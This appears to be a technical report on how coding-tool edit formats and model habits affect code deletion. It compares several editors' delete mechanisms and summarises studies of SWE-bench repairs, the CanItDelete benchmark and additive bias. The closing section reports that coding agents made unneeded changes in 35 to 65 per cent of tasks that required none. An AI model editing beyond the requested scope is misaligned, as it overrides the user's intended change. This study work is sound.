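Anthropic removed the `undo_edit` command from its text editor tool in the version for Claude 4, released in April 2025. The tool also has no delete command, so a model that adds a guard and then finds that it doesn't help has to quote the guard and replace it with nothing, or use another tool.

The program removes exactly the characters that the model quotes. *Text Editor*, from the documentation of Answer.AI's claudette library, includes an example that replaces "new line" with an empty string. The rest of that line, "Let's add a", stays in the file.

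OpenAI's *Apply Patch* describes a tool with three operations: create a file, update it or delete it. Deleting a file takes only its path, however long the file is. To delete part of a file, the model writes a diff. In an example from OpenRouter's *apply patch*, the `@@` marker introduces a nearby line of code in place of line numbers. The discount deletion would look like this:

```
@@ def total(cart):
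     amount = sum(item.price for item in cart.items)
-    amount = amount * 0.9
     return round(amount, 2)
```

The format instructions in the Rust source file *apply patch.rs* call for three unchanged lines on each side of a change by default. A model can remove an obsolete module with very little output, but to remove an obsolete function from a file that also contains useful code, it has to write out every line of the function.

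The advice that comes with a tool might matter as much as its operations. OpenAI recommends that developers steer models towards small, focused diffs. Adding a three-line guard makes a smaller diff than deleting thirty lines, so a model could follow this advice by leaving old code in place. OpenAI also suggests that a model can recover from a failed patch by rereading the file or simplifying the change. Rereading it would help the model quote the old code correctly, but simplifying a rejected deletion might turn it into a guard. The documentation has no data on which option models choose.

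A short `sed` command would delete lines without the long quotation that a diff requires. However, OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* includes an instruction to avoid raw terminal commands when a dedicated tool exists, and it lists `apply_patch` as one of those tools. A model that follows this instruction would delete the lines with a diff.

oh-my-pi has the most explicit approach. Besides its delete commands, which take line numbers and no text, *edit* describes what happens if a model tries to delete lines by replacing them with nothing. The program rejects the edit and tells the model to use `delete`. In Anthropic's tool an empty replacement is the normal way to delete, so a model that forgets the new text removes the old code by accident. oh-my-pi also usually returns a short diff after a successful edit, which gives the model a chance to notice that it deleted the wrong lines.

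### Sketches with missing code

In another kind of tool, the model sketches the change and a second model merges it into the file. According to _can1357, the code editor Cursor uses a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model for the merge. He also quotes Cursor as finding that full rewrites work better than aider-style diffs for files under 400 lines.

The first model keeps the sketch short by replacing unchanged code with a marker such as "existing code". The marker resembles the placeholder comments that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in aider, but the second model treats it as an instruction to keep the original code.

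Deletion is harder to express. This sketch contains only the beginning and end of `total`:

```
def total(cart):
    amount = sum(item.price for item in cart.items)
    return round(amount, 2)
# ... existing code ...
```

The discount line is missing from the sketch, either because the first model is deleting it or because it skipped the line and left out the marker by mistake. The sketch looks the same in both cases. The instructions can resolve this by requiring a marker wherever the first model skips code that should be kept. If two old lines then appear next to each other, any code originally between them should be deleted.

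The rule works only if both models follow it. If the first model omits a marker, the second may delete good code. If the second model doesn't treat an unmarked gap as a deletion, it may restore the stale line. That mistake could be easy to make, because nearly all the lines missing from a typical sketch are supposed to stay.

The table compares the tools on the earlier example, a three-line guard versus a thirty-line deletion. It uses the same assumptions as before, plus ten tokens for each marker in a sketch.

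| Tool | How the model deletes lines | Guard | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's text editor | Quotes them and gives an empty replacement | 40 | 300 |
| OpenAI's `apply_patch` | Writes each one after a minus sign, with context | 90 | 360 |
| GitHub Copilot | Gives a line number and writes each one after a minus sign | 60 | 310 |
| oh-my-pi | Gives the first and last line numbers | 40 | 10 |
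| Sketch and second model | Writes the lines on either side with nothing between them | 70 | 40 |

The model that plans the change can express a long deletion in a sketch with almost as little output as a delete command needs. But the merging model then has to infer the deletion from a gap in the sketch, whereas oh-my-pi's program deletes the lines with the given numbers.

### Why line numbers work better here

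Line numbers have a poor record in edit formats. Aider left them out of its diffs because models got them wrong, and Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned models did badly with diffs that used line numbers to locate edits. Copilot and oh-my-pi still depend on them.

A Copilot patch has one number, while a unified diff needs four for each hunk. Two of those four are line counts, which the model has to write before the lines they describe. In a Copilot patch, the lines after the number show how much to delete. The number refers to the file as shown to the model, so the model doesn't have to adjust it for its earlier edits.

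The model can also copy a line number from the prompt instead of counting lines. Copilot's prompt numbers every line of the file and ends with the cursor's line and its number, which is all the model needs for a completion. Numbering the source code isn't enough by itself, since it raised scores in Cheng and colleagues' tests by less than five points. Models also sometimes copy the numbers into the code. OpenAI tells its Codex models to treat a prefix such as "L123:" as metadata, not part of the line.

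The greatest difference may be that Copilot's format requires the first deleted line to match the line its line number refers to. Cheng and colleagues' program followed the numbers without checking them, so a wrong number damaged the file. Microsoft's teams applied the matching rule to the training data and withheld the reward for patches that broke it, so the model learned to make the line number and the deleted line agree. Cheng and colleagues also trained their models, but only on correct examples, without penalizing the models' own mistakes.

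Bölük's original hashline tagged each line with a short hash for the same purpose. According to _can1357, a model that can recall a line's tag probably knows which line it is editing. This requires no special training, which may be why hashline did well with so many existing models. oh-my-pi's current format uses one tag for the whole file, so it no longer checks the model's choice of line.

Copilot's rules check only the start of a deletion against the file, not the second deleted line or any later one. If a model skips a blank line while copying a thirty-line block, the patch can still pass all seventeen rules. Microsoft's teams don't describe how the editor handles such a patch. A program that matched every line would reject it and leave the whole block in place, while one that only counted lines would delete the first 29 and leave the last.

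## What models leave undeleted in real repository repairs

In most of the experiments so far, someone told the model what to change. In a real repair, the model chooses what to add and remove based on a bug report. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues compare such repairs with those made by the projects' developers.

### Measuring deletions against the developer's

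The repairs come from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks all involve open-source Python projects. For each of five model families, Ebrahimi and colleagues took the latest leaderboard submission made with OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for coding agents. They used the same scaffold throughout because a scaffold can affect how a model edits.

In 377 of the 500 tasks, the developer's patch removes at least one line from a Python file that isn't a test. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the 254 tasks that either all five models solved (197) or all five failed (57).

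For each task, let G be the set of places where the developer deleted a line and M the set of places where the model did. Then

Deletion recall = |G ∩ M| / |G|

If the developer deleted ten lines and the model deleted six of those and three others, its recall is 60 per cent. Its precision, which divides by |M| instead, is 67 per cent. The table averages over tasks, so a task with one deleted line counts as much as a task with twenty.

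| Model | Submitted in 2025 | Recall, solved tasks | Precision, solved tasks | Recall, failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 November | 71.7% | 74.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 68.5% | 69.3% | 29.9% |
| Salesforce SAGE | 3 November | 68.0% | 66.2% | 27.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 30 September | 67.5% | 70.7% | 24.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 16 July | 65.2% | 70.6% | 19.8% |

In the average task they solved, the models left in place 28 to 35 per cent of the code the developer had deleted. They made a much smaller share of the developer's deletions in the tasks they failed, but those tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to deletion.

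Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that every model deletes less than the developers. Recall alone doesn't show this, because a model can miss some of the developer's deletions and make others of its own. In a single task, recall divided by precision equals the number of lines the model deleted divided by the number the developer deleted. Dividing average recall by average precision on solved tasks gives ratios between 0.92 and 1.03. This is only a rough guide, but it suggests that in many of these tasks the models deleted about as many lines as the developers, though not always the same ones.

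Recall also appears to count replaced lines as deletions, because a diff records an altered line as an old line removed and a new line added. A model that fixes the bug by altering a different line from the reference patch would then score zero, even if neither patch leaves unneeded code behind.

### Where the missing deletions are

On the solved tasks, every model had a median recall of 100 per cent, meaning it made all of the developer's deletions in at least half of them. In the lowest quarter of these tasks, recall was at most 39 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 20 per cent for Kimi K2.

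The missing deletions are concentrated in tasks where the developer deleted many lines. When Ebrahimi and colleagues counted every line equally, the models had removed only 44.6 to 51.6 per cent of the lines that developers deleted, well below the per-task averages in the table. For example, a model that removes both lines in one task and 8 of 18 in another has an average recall of 72 per cent, but has removed only half of the lines.

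We would expect this pattern if the length of an edit influences models, because adding a guard takes fewer tokens than deleting code only when the deletion is long. But long deletions are often part of a larger restructuring, and there are usually more ways to restructure code than to correct one line. A model that chose a different but equally good design would also have low recall on these tasks.

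Most of the missing deletions were in files that the models edited, so failing to find the right file explains little of the gap. The models changed the right file for 92.5 to 94.4 per cent of the deleted lines. For 68.1 to 74.4 per cent, they also changed something in the same function or class, or in the same module for code outside any function. Roughly half of the lines they left in place were therefore in a part of the code that they had edited, although a model may edit a long function without identifying every stale line in it.

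### Guarding the old code

Ebrahimi and colleagues then looked at what the models wrote instead. They used a language model, MiniMax-M2.7, to compare each patch with the developer's and assign it to one of three categories. The model had to quote lines from the patches as evidence, and the researchers rejected any label whose quoted lines weren't in the patches.

| Category | Patches | Share of all patches | Share that pass the tests |
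|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-and-Replace: removes or replaces most of the code the developer removed | 1,197 | 50.8% | 85.2% |
| Guard-and-Go: keeps that code and adds a condition or bypass around it | 684 | 29.0% | 72.2% |
| Alternative: fixes the bug elsewhere | 477 | 20.2% | 39.6% |

Guard-and-Go also makes up 29.0 per cent of the passing patches, or 494 of 1,703. In the researchers' own example, the developer deletes an obsolete assignment, while the model keeps it in an `else` branch. A similar patch to the shop's discount would be:

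```
 def total(cart):
     amount = sum(item.price for item in cart.items)
-    amount = amount * 0.9
+    if cart.promo:
+        amount = amount * 0.9
     return round(amount, 2)
```

The price is now right for new carts, but the discount is still in the file. The recall figures may also overstate how much old code the models removed. In this example, the diff has a minus sign before the old line because the model indented it, so a simple count would treat the line as deleted. Ebrahimi and colleagues ignore lines that a developer removes and then restores in the same function, but they describe no such filter for the models' patches.

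The researchers also divided the Guard-and-Go patches into ten forms. These are the five most common:

| Form | Patches | What the patch does |
|---|---|---|
| Live fallback | 221 | Handles the reported case separately and runs the old code for everything else |
| Special case | 95 | Adds a branch or loosens a check for one kind of input |
| Missing element | 60 | Returns a default value when something the old code needs is absent |
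| Symptom patch | 51 | Suppresses the problem where it appears and leaves its source alone |
| Exception capture | 43 | Catches errors from the old code and returns a default value |

Another 80 patches took one of the other five forms, and 134 fitted none of the ten. Only 10 patches redirected the problematic input so that the old code could no longer run. Most of the retained code therefore still handles some inputs, unlike the shop's discount, which no new cart needs. This makes it harder to say that the model should have deleted it.

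The 29.0 per cent figure depends on the language model's judgement. One of the researchers checked which of the ten forms was assigned to each of 50 patches and agreed every time, but this check didn't cover the original choice between three categories. At least 473 of the 2,358 classified patches also come from tasks that the recall analysis excludes, because the 377 tasks with a qualifying deletion could supply at most 1,885 patches from five models. In the excluded tasks, the developer deleted nothing that counts towards recall, so it isn't clear what old code a Guard-and-Go patch could be keeping.

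### Larger patches

Of the passing Guard-and-Go patches, 61.1 per cent were larger than the developer's, and the median patch was 1.67 times as large. The share varied widely between models:

| Model | Passing Guard-and-Go patches larger than the developer's |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% |
| Salesforce SAGE | 50.0% |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.0% |

A shared edit format cannot explain differences this large between models.

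Patch size here means added lines plus deleted lines, which is an imperfect measure of how much code accumulates. If a developer deletes 30 lines and a model adds a three-line guard instead, the model's patch counts as smaller, although it leaves the file 33 lines longer than the developer's patch does. Subtracting deletions from additions would measure how much each patch makes the code grow.

Leftover files may also enlarge some patches. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced another widely used coding agent, found that the agent's patches were larger than the developers' largely because they included code written to reproduce the bug. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't separate such code from the repair in their size comparison.

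### Adding a test for the deletion

Ordinary tests often give the same result for a guard as for a deletion, so Ebrahimi and colleagues added a check for the deletion to some of the tasks. They began with 69 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch. In each suitable task, they chose one important piece of deleted code, such as a condition or a whole block.

The new check reads the source file without running the program, and fails if the chosen code is still in the function, class or file from which the developer removed it. The researchers kept a task only if the check failed on the original code and passed on the developer's version, which left 34 tasks. Four newer models then attempted each task once.

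| Model | Passed the original tests | Also passed the deletion check |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 26 of 34 | 18 of 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 of 34 | 15 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 of 34 | 14 of 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 of 34 | 10 of 34 |
| All attempts | 86 of 136 (63.2%) | 57 of 136 (41.9%) |

Of the 86 patches that passed the original tests, 29 still contained the code that the developer had removed, so the newer models still leave such code behind, at least in these tasks. Each model lost between six and eight tasks, a range too narrow to rank them.

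The drop would probably be smaller across all deletion-heavy tasks. The researchers found a suitable deletion in 63 tasks, but in 24 of them the benchmark's existing tests already covered the deleted code. They built checks only for the other 39 tasks and later had to drop five of those. In the remaining 34, a model was therefore especially likely to pass the existing tests without deleting the code.

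A failed check doesn't prove that a repair is bad either. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the developer's patch is not the only correct one, and a good alternative may keep the chosen code. The check can also miss retained logic, because it compares text. If a model rewrote `amount = amount * 0.9` as `amount *= 0.9`, the repair would pass the check even though it still applied the discount.

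### How the models could edit

OpenHands gives a model both an editor and a command line. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, lists the editor's commands as `view`, `create`, `str_replace` and `insert`. Like Anthropic's editor, it has no delete command, so a model using it to delete thirty lines has to repeat them in `str_replace`, which takes about 300 tokens. Adding a three-line guard takes about 40.

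The models could also delete lines with `sed` on the command line, so the runs don't represent search-and-replace editing alone. SWE-agent's developers found that `sed` was awkward for edits to several lines and didn't immediately show the model the result. These drawbacks might discourage a model from using `sed`, although deleting a range of lines is one of its simpler uses.

The five submissions may not have used exactly the same tools. Two appear, from their names, to come from Z.ai and Salesforce, which may have adapted the scaffold. OpenHands also had a major redesign in 2025. When OpenHands announced an earlier agent, CodeAct 2.1, it described the agent as working through Python and bash commands. By July 2026, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the redesigned version had a terminal and a file editor but no separate tool for running Python.

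The version can affect results. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 64.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with the old version and 72.8 per cent with the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 68.0 per cent with both. The SDK's developers attribute Sonnet 4.5's gain to better support for extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting.

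Even if the tools had been identical, the study couldn't show whether the edit format affected the results, because it had no second format to compare. The five models' recall scores are close together, which could be due to the shared editor, similar training or the tasks themselves. Ebrahimi and colleagues examined the finished patches, not the steps that led to them. OpenHands logs each command, edit and result, so researchers could check the logs to see whether a model tried to delete the old code, had the edit rejected and then added a guard. The researchers don't name the edit tool that the four newer models used in the 34-task test.

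### The missing comparison between formats

No published study appears to report how many lines the same model adds and removes in two different edit formats when it chooses its own repairs for the same tasks. Cheng et al. and Glukhov et al. compared formats while keeping the model and tasks fixed, but they measured whether the edits were correct.

*SWE-bench* (2023), the paper that introduced the original benchmark, compared unified diffs with whole-file rewrites, but counted added and removed lines only for the diffs. Its models wrote each repair in a single response, without tools. When Claude 2 received the files that the developer had edited, it solved 4.8 per cent of the tasks with diffs and 2.2 per cent with rewrites. On the shorter half of the tasks, it solved 7.8 and 3.9 per cent, respectively.

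The SWE-agent paper reports similar counts for an editor in which the model gives the first and last line of a range and the text to replace it. As with hashline, a long deletion takes few tokens to write. The table shows the average number of lines added, followed by the average number removed.

| Model | Format | Model's patches | Developers' patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Unified diff | 4.2 / 1.9 | 12.0 / 5.8 |
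| GPT-4 | Unified diff | 4.4 / 1.5 | 8.4 / 3.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Line range | 16.58 / 1.35 | 11.67 / 4.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Line range | 15.25 / 1.79 | 10.68 / 3.61 |

With unified diffs, Claude 2 removed about a third as many lines as the developers did, and GPT-4 removed about two-fifths as many. With the line-range editor, GPT-4 Turbo removed a third as many and Claude 3 Opus half as many. Having an easy way to delete lines was evidently not enough to make these models delete as much as developers do.

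The table can't show whether the line-range editor helped, because the models differ and only those using that editor worked as agents. The high counts of added lines in the last two rows are also poor evidence of accretion, since they include code written to reproduce bugs. This code should affect the counts of removed lines less. When GPT-4 Turbo solved the task, it removed an average of 1.32 lines, compared with the developers' 1.98.

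The figures for unified diffs also exclude patches that didn't apply. Including them raises Claude 2's averages to 6.6 lines added and 3.3 removed, which implies that its rejected patches added around ten lines each and removed five or six, far more than the patches that applied. Collections of successful patches can therefore understate how many lines a model tried to delete, because they omit some of its longer deletions. An agent that can retry a failed edit should lose fewer of these deletions.

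Old code can survive even when no edit is rejected, as one of Claude 2's successful diffs shows. The `subplots` function in the plotting library matplotlib accepted `True` and `False` for an option but not 1 and 0. The developer rewrote the check and deleted a warning about integers, which made that part of the file nine lines shorter. Claude 2's patch also passes the tests, but it adds 1 and 0 to the existing check as special cases and keeps the warning. A comment above the warning gives `subplots(1, 2, 1)` as the mistake it was meant to catch, but that call no longer triggers the warning after Claude 2's change.

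The SWE-agent paper compares different editing tools for a single model. On the same 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0 per cent with the line-range editor and 10.3 per cent when it had to use `sed` or overwrite whole files. The paper reports only success rates for this comparison, but counting the lines in the two sets of patches would provide much of the missing evidence on how editing tools affect what models leave undeleted.

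The developers also tracked failed edits, which the editor rejected for introducing errors such as bad syntax. GPT-4 Turbo had at least one failed edit in 51.7 per cent of its runs on the full benchmark. The agent often kept editing the same piece of code, and after one failure it had only a 57.2 per cent chance of eventually making a successful edit. It seems more likely that the agent got stuck on an edit than that it switched to an easier one, although the developers didn't compare the content of successive attempts.

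A more recent agent could be used for a similar count. *SWE-Edit* (2026) replaces a string-replacement editor with a tool that passes viewing and editing to separate language models, and leaves the command line unchanged. Comparing the lines deleted with each tool would test the whole editing system, not the format alone, because the new tool also changes how the main model reads files.

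## Tests in which deletion is the whole task

In a real repair, a model may leave old code in place because it never found the code, chose another design, or didn't consider deleting anything. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* narrows down these explanations with a second benchmark, CanItDelete. In each task, the model receives one file and a request to remove something, and the correct edit adds nothing.

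### How CanItDelete works

To find the tasks, Ebrahimi and colleagues searched the histories of the 100 most-starred active public repositories in Python and the same number in JavaScript. They found 79,074 edits that deleted lines from a file and added none. They then ranked these edits by

d = (p_L + p_C + p_H) / 3

Here p_L is the share of candidate edits whose files are as long as this edit's or shorter, p_C is the share that delete as many lines or fewer, and p_H is the share that have as many hunks or fewer. An edit with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.8.

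The benchmark consists of the 200 highest-scoring edits, with at most one from any commit. The median task removes 34 lines in four places from a 1,551-line file. These are extreme cases, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at routine deletions.

GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the requests from the original files and the developers' diffs. Half of the requests have eight words or fewer. A language model and then an author checked that each request covered all the important deletions and that a reader could find them from the file alone.

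The scoring program checks, without using a language model, that all the targeted code is gone and that the remaining code has the same structure as the developer's version. Commenting out the old code, moving it into a branch that never runs, or returning before it all count as failures, so a guard above the shop's discount would fail. The scoring program also distinguishes between copies of the same line. If `total` and `refund` both contain the discount, a model gets no credit for deleting it from the wrong function.

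This strictness can penalise reasonable edits. Suppose the developer deleted the discount but left the constant `PROMO_RATE`, which nothing else uses. A model that removed both would fail, although a reviewer might prefer its version.

### How twelve models failed

Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most tasks, 79.0 per cent, and Qwen3-30B solved the fewest, 18.0 per cent. Nine tasks were solved by all twelve models, and 19 were solved by none. In 69.8 per cent of the failures, the model left some of the targeted code in the file, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call incomplete deletion. In the rest, it removed all the targeted code but also made a change it shouldn't have.

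The table shows the three most common kinds of failure for seven of the models, as shares of each model's failures.

| Model | Tasks solved | Adds code and keeps the target | Removes only part of the target | Removes too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 12% | 40% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 21% | 6% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 67% | 24% | 11% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 35% | 23% | 32% |
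| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| Qwen3-30B | 18% | 32% | 26% | 9% |

Across all twelve models in Ebrahimi and colleagues' study, removing too much accounts for about 27 per cent of failures. That is slightly more than partial removal or adding code while keeping the target, which each account for about a quarter. Ebrahimi and colleagues compare adding code while keeping the target to Guard-and-Go and describe it as the dominant failure, which their figures don't quite support.

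The best models rarely added new code instead of deleting. Opus 4.8 did so in about 5 of the 200 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 11. Guard-and-Go patches were far more common in the SWE-bench repairs, where the bug reports didn't ask for a deletion. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that models add many guards because they fail to identify when code should be removed.

Newer models also make different mistakes. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, incomplete deletions fell from 114 to 20, while complete deletions that came with another unwanted change rose from 14 to 32.

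### Four levels of help

Ebrahimi and colleagues then gave five of the models increasingly precise instructions. Each level kept the earlier guidance and added to it. For a version of `pricing.py` with the discount in two functions, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| Plain request | "Remove the promotional discount." |
| No workarounds | Delete the code completely, without guards, disabled branches or replacement code. |
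| Regions named | The code is in `total` and `refund`. |
| Exact lines | Delete lines 3 and 9 and keep all other text unchanged. |

Provider failures left Opus 4.8 with usable answers at all four levels for only 173 tasks. The other models have 200.

| Model | Plain request | No workarounds | Regions named | Exact lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 87.5% |
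| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 56.5% |

Forbidding workarounds changed success by no more than 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Some targeted code remained in 220 of 973 answers to the plain request and in 221 of 973 answers to the request that forbade workarounds. The leftover code evidently didn't result from the models treating a guard as enough to satisfy the request. The instruction might still have turned some guards into partial deletions, but the published results for each instruction level don't separate the two.

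Naming the regions raised success by 0 to 7 points over the plain request, but 199 answers still left targeted code behind. Giving the exact lines raised success by 6.5 to 31.5 points and reduced incomplete deletions to 54, 35 of them from Qwen3-235B.

The remaining failures were mostly of the other kind:

| Model | Incomplete deletion, plain request | Incomplete deletion, exact lines | Other unwanted changes, plain request | Other unwanted changes, exact lines |
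|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.5% | 0.6% | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.0% | 3.0% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0% | 3.0% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 26.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 39 tasks even when given the exact lines to delete. In 33 of them, it removed all the targeted code but also deleted too much or changed something else. The prompt required the model to preserve everything outside the marked lines, so these edits were errors, although some, such as tidying up a leftover constant, might be excusable after a plain request.

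### The missing detail about format

Ebrahimi and colleagues don't state how the models wrote their edits and have not yet released the prompts. Whole-file rewrites seem most likely. The models received the complete file, and when the researchers later prepared single-file training examples, they had another model write out the complete edited file. Their list of failures also has no category for edits that failed to apply, which they would probably have needed if the models had written search-and-replace blocks or diffs.

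If the models rewrote whole files, the length of the edit can't explain why they kept the old code. At ten tokens per line, deleting the old code in the median task would take about 15,170 tokens of output, while keeping it and adding a three-line guard in each of the four places would take 15,630. With search-and-replace blocks, the guards would be the shorter edit, at about 200 tokens compared with 340 for the deletions.

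In the exact-lines test, models were told which lines to delete, and the number of incomplete deletions fell by three-quarters. This information didn't make the deletions any shorter to write in a whole-file rewrite or a search-and-replace block, so most of the incomplete deletions must have had some cause other than the number of tokens.

An edit format could still make deletion error-prone. If the models had to quote the old code, for example, having the exact lines in the prompt may have helped them quote it correctly. In a whole-file rewrite, the model must copy about 1,500 lines that should stay, and it could accidentally omit some. If it dropped one line in every 10,000 at random, about 14 per cent of its files would be missing at least one.

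Copying errors of this kind could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol made unwanted changes about equally often at all four levels. But if Opus 4.8 also wrote whole files, its rate of 1.7 per cent with the exact lines shows that a model can copy files of this length reliably. Checking where the unwanted changes occur would help to separate the causes. Lines missing far from the marked ones would suggest copying errors, while extra deletions right next to them would suggest that the model misjudged the boundary.

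### Whether the boundary is the hard part

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the models' main problem is not knowing where a deletion ends. Naming the regions had only a small effect, which supports this. A model that knows which functions to edit but not which lines to remove can still leave part of a feature behind, as the SWE-bench models often did in functions they had edited.

Exact lines show a model the boundary of the deletion, but they also settle what the request means. A model may not be able to tell from eight words whether to remove a helper function along with the feature that calls it, even if the people and models checking the request thought the answer was clear. A model that chose differently from the developer would do better with exact lines even if it had no difficulty deleting code.

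The instruction to preserve all other text appears only at the exact-lines level, and it could also account for some of the improvement. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) asked models to repair 400 short Python functions with small bugs. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced unnecessary changes in all 50 combinations of model and settings. The paper's measure of excess editing fell from 0.195 to 0.131 on average. A similar effect may explain why Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 made fewer unwanted changes when given the exact lines. It can't explain the drop in incomplete deletions, because an instruction to preserve code wouldn't lead a model to delete more.

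If the main difficulty is finding the boundaries of a deletion, the edit format could still matter by affecting how accurately the model marks them, rather than how much it has to write. With line ranges, the model has to give the last line of each deletion, which Liu's small model often got wrong. A command like oh-my-pi's `delete block` removes that step. In a whole-file rewrite, the model doesn't have to give the last line, but it must resume copying at the right one.

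These differences affect how a model expresses a boundary it has already chosen, but they don't help it decide whether a helper function belongs to the feature. The four levels don't separate choosing a boundary from expressing it, because a prompt with exact lines removes the need to choose and may also make the boundary easier to express. A simple test to separate them would have the model list the lines it intends to delete before it writes the edit. If the list is right but the edit is wrong, the format is a plausible cause.

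### Training a model to delete

To test whether training on deletion would help, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained two copies of an in-house model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one on a mixture of code data totalling 15.9 billion tokens, and the other on the same data plus 12,821 examples of deletion, which made up about 0.7 per cent of its tokens.

For 10,000 of the examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 removed code from a single file, and the researchers kept only answers that met CanItDelete's criteria. The other 2,821 came from a coding agent that deleted code from at least two files in a repository. Each of these examples had to pass a test that failed before the deletion. The training data included none of the benchmark's tasks.

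| Measure | Without deletion examples | With deletion examples |
|---|---|---|
| CanItDelete: solved | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| CanItDelete: incomplete deletion | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| CanItDelete: complete deletion, other unwanted changes | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| CanItEdit | 44.3% | 45.7% |
| EditBench (other requested edits) | 39.3% | 39.1% |

The examples reduced incomplete deletion by 13.9 percentage points, but only about half of that reduction became correct edits. In the rest, the model removed all the targeted code but also damaged something else, usually by deleting too much.

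The gain on SWE-bench Verified is about 27 more solved tasks out of 500. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute it to deletion, which most of the tasks involve, but they don't report whether the newly solved tasks had long deletions. The 2,821 repository examples also gave the model practice at working as an agent, which could raise its score on any repository task. Training a third copy on the same number of repository examples without the focus on deletion would show how much of the gain came from that practice.

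The scores are averages of three test runs, but the researchers trained each copy only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training. The two copies had the same training recipe and, as far as the paper indicates, answered in the same format, so the results are still evidence that training data can change how much a model deletes when the edit format stays the same.

### Habits of adding

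The shortage of deletions in code-editing data may reflect a wider habit among the people who wrote the text that models learn from.

In 2021, Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse and two colleagues published a series of experiments on how people improve things. *Why Our Brains Miss Opportunities to Improve through Subtraction* (Tor, 2021) summarises their finding that people quickly think of things to add but need more thought to come up with things to remove. In one experiment, people had to stabilise a Lego platform that rested on a single corner brick. They could add bricks to support it or remove the corner brick and let the platform sit flat.

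The bias may be less general than those experiments suggested. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, repeated the Lego task with 55 adults. They found a clear bias only when they grouped people who both added and removed bricks with those who only added. Adults in their study also showed no overall preference for adding when they made neutral grid patterns symmetrical, and Swedish adults were more likely than Americans to remove things.

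Language models also tend to add rather than remove in problems unrelated to code. In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) asked models to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always answered "abba" rather than "bb". The largest Llama 3.1 model added a letter in 97.85 per cent of its answers, but with "abab" it added one only about two-thirds of the time. When asked how to make a tower of five Lego bricks and one of four the same height, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added a brick, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 removed one in 98.10 per cent of its answers. The tendency therefore varies greatly with the model and the exact problem.

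These models answered in a sentence, so no edit format made one choice harder to write than the other. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, tested the role of effort more directly. They had people and GPT-4 edit a summary or make a small grid symmetrical. GPT-4 added material in 70.7 per cent of its answers, and people did so in 57.0 per cent of theirs.

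In some versions of the tasks, removing took fewer steps than adding. In the summary task, for example, an acceptable answer had to be at least 6 words shorter or at least 18 words longer. When removing was easier, people added less often, but GPT-4 added more often. The newer GPT-4o added less often in the summary task, but its behavior didn't change in the grid task. Both models are old now, and fewer steps doesn't necessarily mean fewer tokens, but these results give little support to the idea that models reliably choose the easier change.

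*When Models Edit Too Much* shows the habit in code repairs. One function needed only a single line changed, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and other processing that the tests didn't require. The prompt was to "fix and complete" the function, so the model probably wrote the whole function out. If so, it added the extra lines even though each one made its answer longer.

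A habit of adding code fits the SWE-bench repairs better than it fits the CanItDelete results. Uhler and colleagues note that people remove things more often when the instructions mention removal as an option, and every CanItDelete request mentions it. If models merely overlooked deletion, these explicit requests should have solved most of the problem. They may have done so for Opus 4.8, which almost never added code instead of deleting it, but Qwen3-30B still added code instead in about a quarter of the tasks.

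### The urge to change something

Coding agents also edit code when they should leave it alone. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified after applying the developers' fixes to the code. The right response was to change nothing except perhaps tests or documentation. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 per cent of the tasks.

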